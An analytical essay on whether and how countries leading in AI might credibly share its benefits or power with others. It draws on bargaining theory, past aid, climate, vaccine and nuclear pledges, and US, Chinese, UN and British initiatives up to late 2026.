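A country might share AI because it thinks it should, or because it wants something in return. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, who work at Google DeepMind, defend the first reason. They argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who did nothing to create it, and they give five arguments:

- People have rights to essentials such as food, health care and education, and technology is often the best available way to provide them.
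- Anyone who can do enormous good at little cost to themselves ought to do it.
- It is unfair that life depends so much on birthplace. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is 15 times as likely to die before the age of five as one born in a rich country.
- AI builds on knowledge that people all over the world created over centuries, and on minerals, data and work from many countries today.
- The rules of the world economy favour rich countries, and those who profit from unfair rules should help to put things right.

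The arguments support different amounts of sharing. The argument from rights no longer applies once everyone has the essentials, while the argument from birthplace applies as long as people's prospects are unequal. Inventors can still earn more than others under this view, but they can't claim all the benefits. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh don't insist on any particular method of sharing, so ordinary sales could be enough if everyone could afford the product.

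One objection to the second argument is that advanced AI is expensive to build. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that the cost should be compared with the good AI could do. If they are right, the duty to share grows stronger as AI makes its owners richer, even if they need other people less. But the duty itself gives recipients no way to enforce it.

A country that leads in AI has more reason to share the benefits if it gets something in return. Dennis and colleagues suggest that a leader could offer benefits to countries that adopt safety standards or stay out of a race to build the most advanced AI. Suppose a follower has a 10 percent chance of winning a race for a prize worth 1,000, and racing costs it 50. Its expected gain from racing is 50. If it drops out, the leader's chance of winning rises from 90 to 100 percent, which is worth 100 to the leader. Any payment between 50 and 100 therefore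 leaves both better off. But if the payment is due after the follower has closed its laboratories, the leader can refuse to pay.

### Why a rising country's promise is hard to believe

A country whose power is growing can't guarantee that it won't demand more later. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), showed that this problem can lead to war even when both sides understand each other perfectly and would prefer peace.

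Suppose countries A and B share an income of 100 a year equally, and each values next year's income at 90 percent of this year's. The whole income, received forever, is then worth 1,000 today. The winner of a war would take all of it, and fighting would cost each side 50. At present each has an even chance of winning, so war is worth 450 to each of them. Splitting the income equally forever is worth 500 to each, so both prefer peace.

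Now suppose AI will raise A's chance of winning to 90 percent next year. War would then be worth only 50 to B, so A could cut B's share to 5 a year without provoking a fight. Even if A gave B the entire 100 this year, B could count on a total of only 145. B does better by attacking now, even though both would be better off with a lasting equal split.

Fearon sees this problem in the lead-up to the First World War. German leaders feared Russia's growing army. Russia could have promised not to press Austria too hard in the Balkans, but a stronger Russia would have had every reason to press harder, so Germany would have had no good reason to believe the promise. Fearon thinks this made Germany more willing to risk a war, though he doesn't think it caused the war by itself.

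The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the argument to AI far more capable than people. Other countries would much rather receive a share of the wealth from this AI than risk a nuclear war, but they might not believe the leading country's offer to share, because it could keep everything if it became too strong for anyone to punish.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use AI to threaten their survival, which is a smaller promise than sharing AI's benefits. They find that spending money now to show good intentions proves little, because an aggressive government would spend just as much to avoid being attacked before its AI was ready. By the same reasoning, generous aid today is weak evidence that a country will share once it no longer needs other countries. Its intentions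 may also change, either because a new government takes over or because power changes the people in the current one.

A deposit that the leader would lose by breaking its promise works better in theory. But the deposit has to be worth more than the leader could gain by cheating, and AI might shrink the deposit's relative value. If the leader deposited a tenth of its yearly income and AI then made its economy ten times as large, the deposit would be worth only a hundredth of its new yearly income.

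Patell and Guest are more hopeful about cases where the future is uncertain, as it is now. In the example where A gives B the full 100 this year, if B is sure that A will become much stronger, it needs to be about 75 percent confident that A will then go back to sharing equally. If B thinks there is only an even chance that A will become much stronger, and expects equal shares otherwise, about 51 percent is enough. So a promise that would be too weak if B were certain of A's future dominance could still prevent a war.

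### Sharing power instead of money

Fearon's remedy is for the rising country to limit its new strength or transfer some of it. In the example, suppose A gives B enough of its AI that A's chance of winning rises only to 55 percent. B can then insist on at least 40 a year from next year. Together with the full 100 B gets this year, that is worth 460, slightly more than B would get by attacking. A gets 540, also more than it would get from war. European powers once did something similar when a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too.

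This is why some people who study AI agreements distinguish sharing benefits from sharing power. Money and access to AI on a supplier's computers are benefits, and the leading country can stop providing them. A copy of the model, control of a large data centre or a veto over how the leading country uses its AI gives the recipient power. With enough power, the recipient can defend its share without relying on the leading country's goodwill.

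*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a more limited exchange, in which the follower stops pursuing one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries. The agreement can hold where a promise of money would fail, because the shared knowledge keeps the follower able to resume racing if the leader cheats. When the prize for winning is large, the agreement works only if the leader's advantage is neither too small nor too large. A follower that is almost level may prefer to race, and one that is far behind can't credibly threaten to.

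A leader that shares power takes serious risks, because the recipient could use it to demand more, help the leader's enemies or build weapons. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands near Leningrad, partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to press for more. The refusal contributed to a war that both sides wanted to avoid. Powell (2006) shows that this danger has the same basic cause as the danger from a country whose power is rising. A transfer can therefore frighten the leader for the same reason it reassures the follower, which is that it gives the follower power.

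Technology meant for peaceful purposes can also be put to military use. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium made in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Sharing AI might even start the race it was meant to prevent, because a follower that catches up has a better chance of winning.

In 1946, when the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, it offered to share control of nuclear technology under the Baruch Plan. An international authority would have taken over dangerous nuclear work, and the United States would have given up its bombs once inspections were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International control of powerful technology*, find that such radical schemes can win broad support when a technology threatens people's existence. The plan still failed, because neither side would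 accept being the weaker one while it took effect.

A leading country could instead try to make breaking its promise impossible, for example by building AI that refuses to help attack other countries. Patell and Guest point out that nobody can yet make AI refuse reliably. Other governments would also have to check that no secret system existed, and that the AI would not help build a successor without the same limits.

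While the countries leading in AI still need chips, customers and allies from abroad, breaking a promise would hurt them, so arrangements less drastic than a transfer of power can make their promises believable. Only a transfer of power would do so if the leading country were certain to become unstoppable and to want everything for itself.

### How well countries have kept similar promises

Governments have often promised to share money or technology with poorer countries. The table shows five of these promises.

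| Promise | Date | What countries promised | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign aid | 1970 | 0.7 percent of rich countries' national income, or about $420 billion in 2023 | $223 billion in 2023 |
| Climate finance | 2009 | $100 billion a year by 2020 | $83 billion in 2020, $90 billion in 2021 and $116 billion in 2022 |
| Covid vaccines, through COVAX | 2020 | 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 | 1 billion by January 2022 and nearly 2 billion by the end of 2023 |
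| Peaceful nuclear technology, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1968 | "The fullest possible exchange", with no sum | Continuing help, including a fund of about €90 million a year in the early 2020s |
| The Cali Fund for genetic data | 2024 | 1 percent of profits or 0.1 percent of revenue from large companies that use the data, paid voluntarily | A first payment of $1,000 in November 2025 |

Dennis and colleagues note that only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the aid target in 2023. Even putting the target into law did not guarantee payment. Britain did so in 2015, but cut its aid to 0.5 percent of national income in 2021 and in 2025 announced a further cut to 0.3 percent by 2027.

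Rich countries as a group gave about a third of a percent of their income as aid in both 1970 and 2023, though they had become much richer by then. If AI made their economies ten times as large and they still gave 0.37 percent, aid would be about $2.2 trillion a year, or about $3,200 for each of the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty. But governments might give a smaller share once they needed less from poorer countries, and aid fell in both 2024 and 2025.

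Rich countries met the climate finance goal two years late. Most of the public money was loans, so it was worth much less to recipients, who have to repay them, than the headline figure. But the goal had a set amount and a deadline, and the OECD's published count made the shortfall embarrassing. Rich countries also had a continuing reason to pay, because they wanted developing countries to cut their own emissions.

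COVAX was supposed to buy vaccines for rich and poor countries together. Its target was clear, but governments wanted the same scarce doses for their own people. Rich countries bought most of the early supply directly from manufacturers. In March 2021 India, home to COVAX's main early supplier, restricted exports during its own outbreak. Many of the delayed doses arrived after rich countries had more than they could use, and by then the doses were less valuable to the recipients.

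The nuclear bargain has lasted longest. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to build them and to admit inspectors, and in return they could get help with reactors, medicine and farming. Only nine countries now have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many people expected in the 1960s, though this is also partly because the United States protects its allies. The promise to share technology was vague enough to be easy to keep, and the nuclear powers have done much less to keep their promise in the same treaty to work towards disarmament.

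The recipients of the Cali Fund have nothing to withhold from companies that don't pay into it. Companies can already download most of the genetic data free from public databases, and they lose nothing by not paying. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, describe a similar pattern in global health, where poorer countries provide genetic material for research but often don't receive the resulting products.

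Countries kept their promises better when they still wanted something from the recipients and could give without running short themselves. A precise target helped but wasn't enough, as COVAX showed. Five cases can't prove a rule, but they suggest that a promise of computing power would be among the hardest to keep, since chips are as scarce during an AI race as vaccines were in 2021. Copies of a model are cheap to make, so a promise to share them would be easier to keep. But a leading country that saw the model as a military advantage would still have a strong reason not to share it.

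### What governments offer in late 2026

Most American offers are sales. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme to export complete packages of American AI, including chips, data centres and models. Groups of companies assemble the packages, and the government can support them with loans and guarantees. Only the subsidy in these sales counts as benefit sharing. If the government lends a buyer $100 million at 3 percent interest when a bank would charge 7 percent, the subsidy is worth $4 million a year.

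The United States also promised some direct help in 2024, when the State Department announced a $100 million partnership for training and wider access to AI in developing countries. The next administration closed USAID, the main American aid agency, in 2025.

The United States can easily withdraw access to American models, as it showed when it cut off Fable 5 in 2026. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that plans around such access can end up more vulnerable than if it had never had it. Chips in a buyer's own data centre are harder to take back, though the buyer still needs replacements.

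China combines diplomatic promises with free models. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 names shared benefits as a basic principle. In 2024 China made a concrete but very small commitment to hold ten AI training programmes and seminars for developing countries by the end of 2025.

China's open-weight models matter more because nobody can take back a model that users have already downloaded. But the companies that publish these models have not promised to keep releasing them. They could make their next models private, and the free ones would then fall further behind each month.

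The United Nations has plans for sharing AI benefits but little money to carry them out. Its Global Dialogue on AI Governance lets countries discuss AI but has no benefits to distribute. Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a global fund to build AI skills and computing capacity in developing countries. Contributions would be voluntary, and the $3 billion target is less than 40 cents for each person in the world.

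Britain's proposed Manchester Compact is at an even earlier stage. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to seek the compact during its 2027 G20 presidency. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks, independent checks and beneficial use. The proposal does not yet include money or technology for other countries, so there is nothing to deliver or withdraw. Leading countries could use the compact to offer access to AI in return for safety commitments, a bargain like the nuclear one.

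Poorer countries may get better terms from the rivalry between the United States and China than from any of these promises. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India could use its huge market to demand access to the best models and help building its own. Smaller countries could try the same as a group. But the rivalry also pressures them to choose a side, and a country that has built its systems around one supplier can no longer easily threaten to switch to the other.
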